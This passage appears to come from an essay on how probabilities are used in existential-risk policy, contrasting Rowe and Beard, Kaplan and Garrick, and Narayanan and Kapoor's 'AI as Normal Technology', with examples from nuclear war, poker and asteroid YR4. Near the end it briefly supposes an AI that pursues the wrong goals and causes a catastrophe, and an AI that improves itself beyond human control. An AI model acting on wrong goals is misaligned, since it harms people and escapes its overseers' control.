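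Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, had pointed out that different uses of a probability require different degrees of accuracy. Comparing the costs and benefits of a measure requires a fairly accurate probability. Deciding which danger deserves attention first may require only a ranking, and groups that want to work together may need to agree only on an upper or lower limit. They warned that people easily misapply a figure produced for another purpose, such as raising awareness.

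Rowe and Beard cite an estimate that the chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7% a year, with 90% confidence. The top of that range is 7,000 times the bottom. Over ten years, the lower figure means a 1 in 10,000 chance of war and the upper one slightly more than an even chance. They thought the width of the range and its high upper end were reasons to pay more attention to the risk. That is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to fund research on early-warning systems, but Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept such an estimate as grounds for a burdensome restriction, because people who believe the lower figure could reasonably object.

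Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply their strictest standard to every decision. They support forecasts of AI milestones, such as economic effects, because people can check them. They also think a government has less need to satisfy every reasonable person when it is only preparing for economic disruption. A government therefore owes people more justification when it asks them to give up more.

In 1981, Kaplan and Garrick took almost the opposite attitude to missing data. They told people who thought there was too little data to use probability that there is nothing else to use when data are short. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that "probabilities carry no authority by themselves", and that people trust numbers more than words because numbers usually come from a sound method.

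Both positions can be right. Suppose an official thinks the risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1 in a million or 1 in 10. Kaplan and Garrick could show this uncertainty as a curve with an average of about 1 in 20. Nearly all of that average comes from the higher figure, so a policy based on it will not be acceptable to a citizen who sees no reason to believe the higher figure. Kaplan and Garrick's method helps the official express uncertainty honestly without giving the citizen a reason to share it.

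Nuclear regulators have imposed costs on plant owners partly on the basis of experts' probabilities, which is an awkward precedent for Narayanan and Kapoor. They could answer that outside reviewers had challenged those probabilities and that engineers had records for many of the other inputs.

A reader commenting on the essay raised a problem with all three kinds of estimate. A policymaker needs to know how much a measure would reduce the risk. For an asteroid, this is fairly clear, since scientists can estimate the chance of a collision if nobody tries to divert it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Beard and colleagues had assumed that people would continue to reduce risks about as much as they do now. This assumption gives an estimate a definite meaning, but the estimate doesn't show how much a new law would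 reduce the risk.

### The 2025 restatement

Narayanan and Kapoor restate the division briefly in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long paper they published in April 2025 with the Knight First Amendment Institute (which has no connection to Frank Knight). They now call inductive and deductive estimates "grounded", and describe subjective ones as forecasters' ungrounded personal judgments. The three ways to convince a sceptic have become two, and estimates that use neither have a separate name.

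The 2024 version also replaces Sherlock Holmes with poker as the example of deduction. In Texas hold 'em, a common form of the game, a player with four hearts and one card to come has seen six cards, so 9 of the remaining 46 would give a fifth heart, a chance of about 20%. This calculation again relies on symmetry, which brings the middle class closer to Bernoulli's dice than to the engineers' fault trees.

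The paper adds a new category, speculative risk, for risks that might turn out to be zero, if research could show this. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Narayanan and Kapoor say the true chance was either 0% or 100%, and that further measurements settled which. By contrast, they think a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, so more observation is unlikely to settle it. They class the danger that an AI pursues the wrong goals and causes a catastrophe as speculative.

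"Speculative" suggests weak evidence, but astronomers calculated the 2% from measurements of the asteroid's path. The new category therefore cuts across the old division.

| | Speculative risk | Not speculative |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded estimate | Impact of asteroid YR4 | Car accidents |
| Mostly judgment | Catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals | Nuclear war |

The line between the columns is also less firm than it looks. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argued that in engineering, whether an uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends on what the analyst can find out. Likewise, someone with access to secret war plans and warning systems might learn a good deal about the risk of nuclear war. The category still helps in choosing research, because funders can use it to direct money towards questions that evidence could settle.

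Narayanan and Kapoor announced in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that they were expanding their framework into a book for publication in 2027. They had also renamed their newsletter after the April paper.

The paper's case against a catastrophe relies partly on how organisations have adopted technology in the past. Narayanan and Kapoor expect an AI that takes commands too literally to fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusts it with important ones. They give no probability for this, and in 2024 they had accepted that past technologies could offer qualitative insights. Even so, they treat earlier technologies as a reference class for AI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects that comparison. It predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and will become so capable that arguments about what it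 cannot do will be irrelevant.
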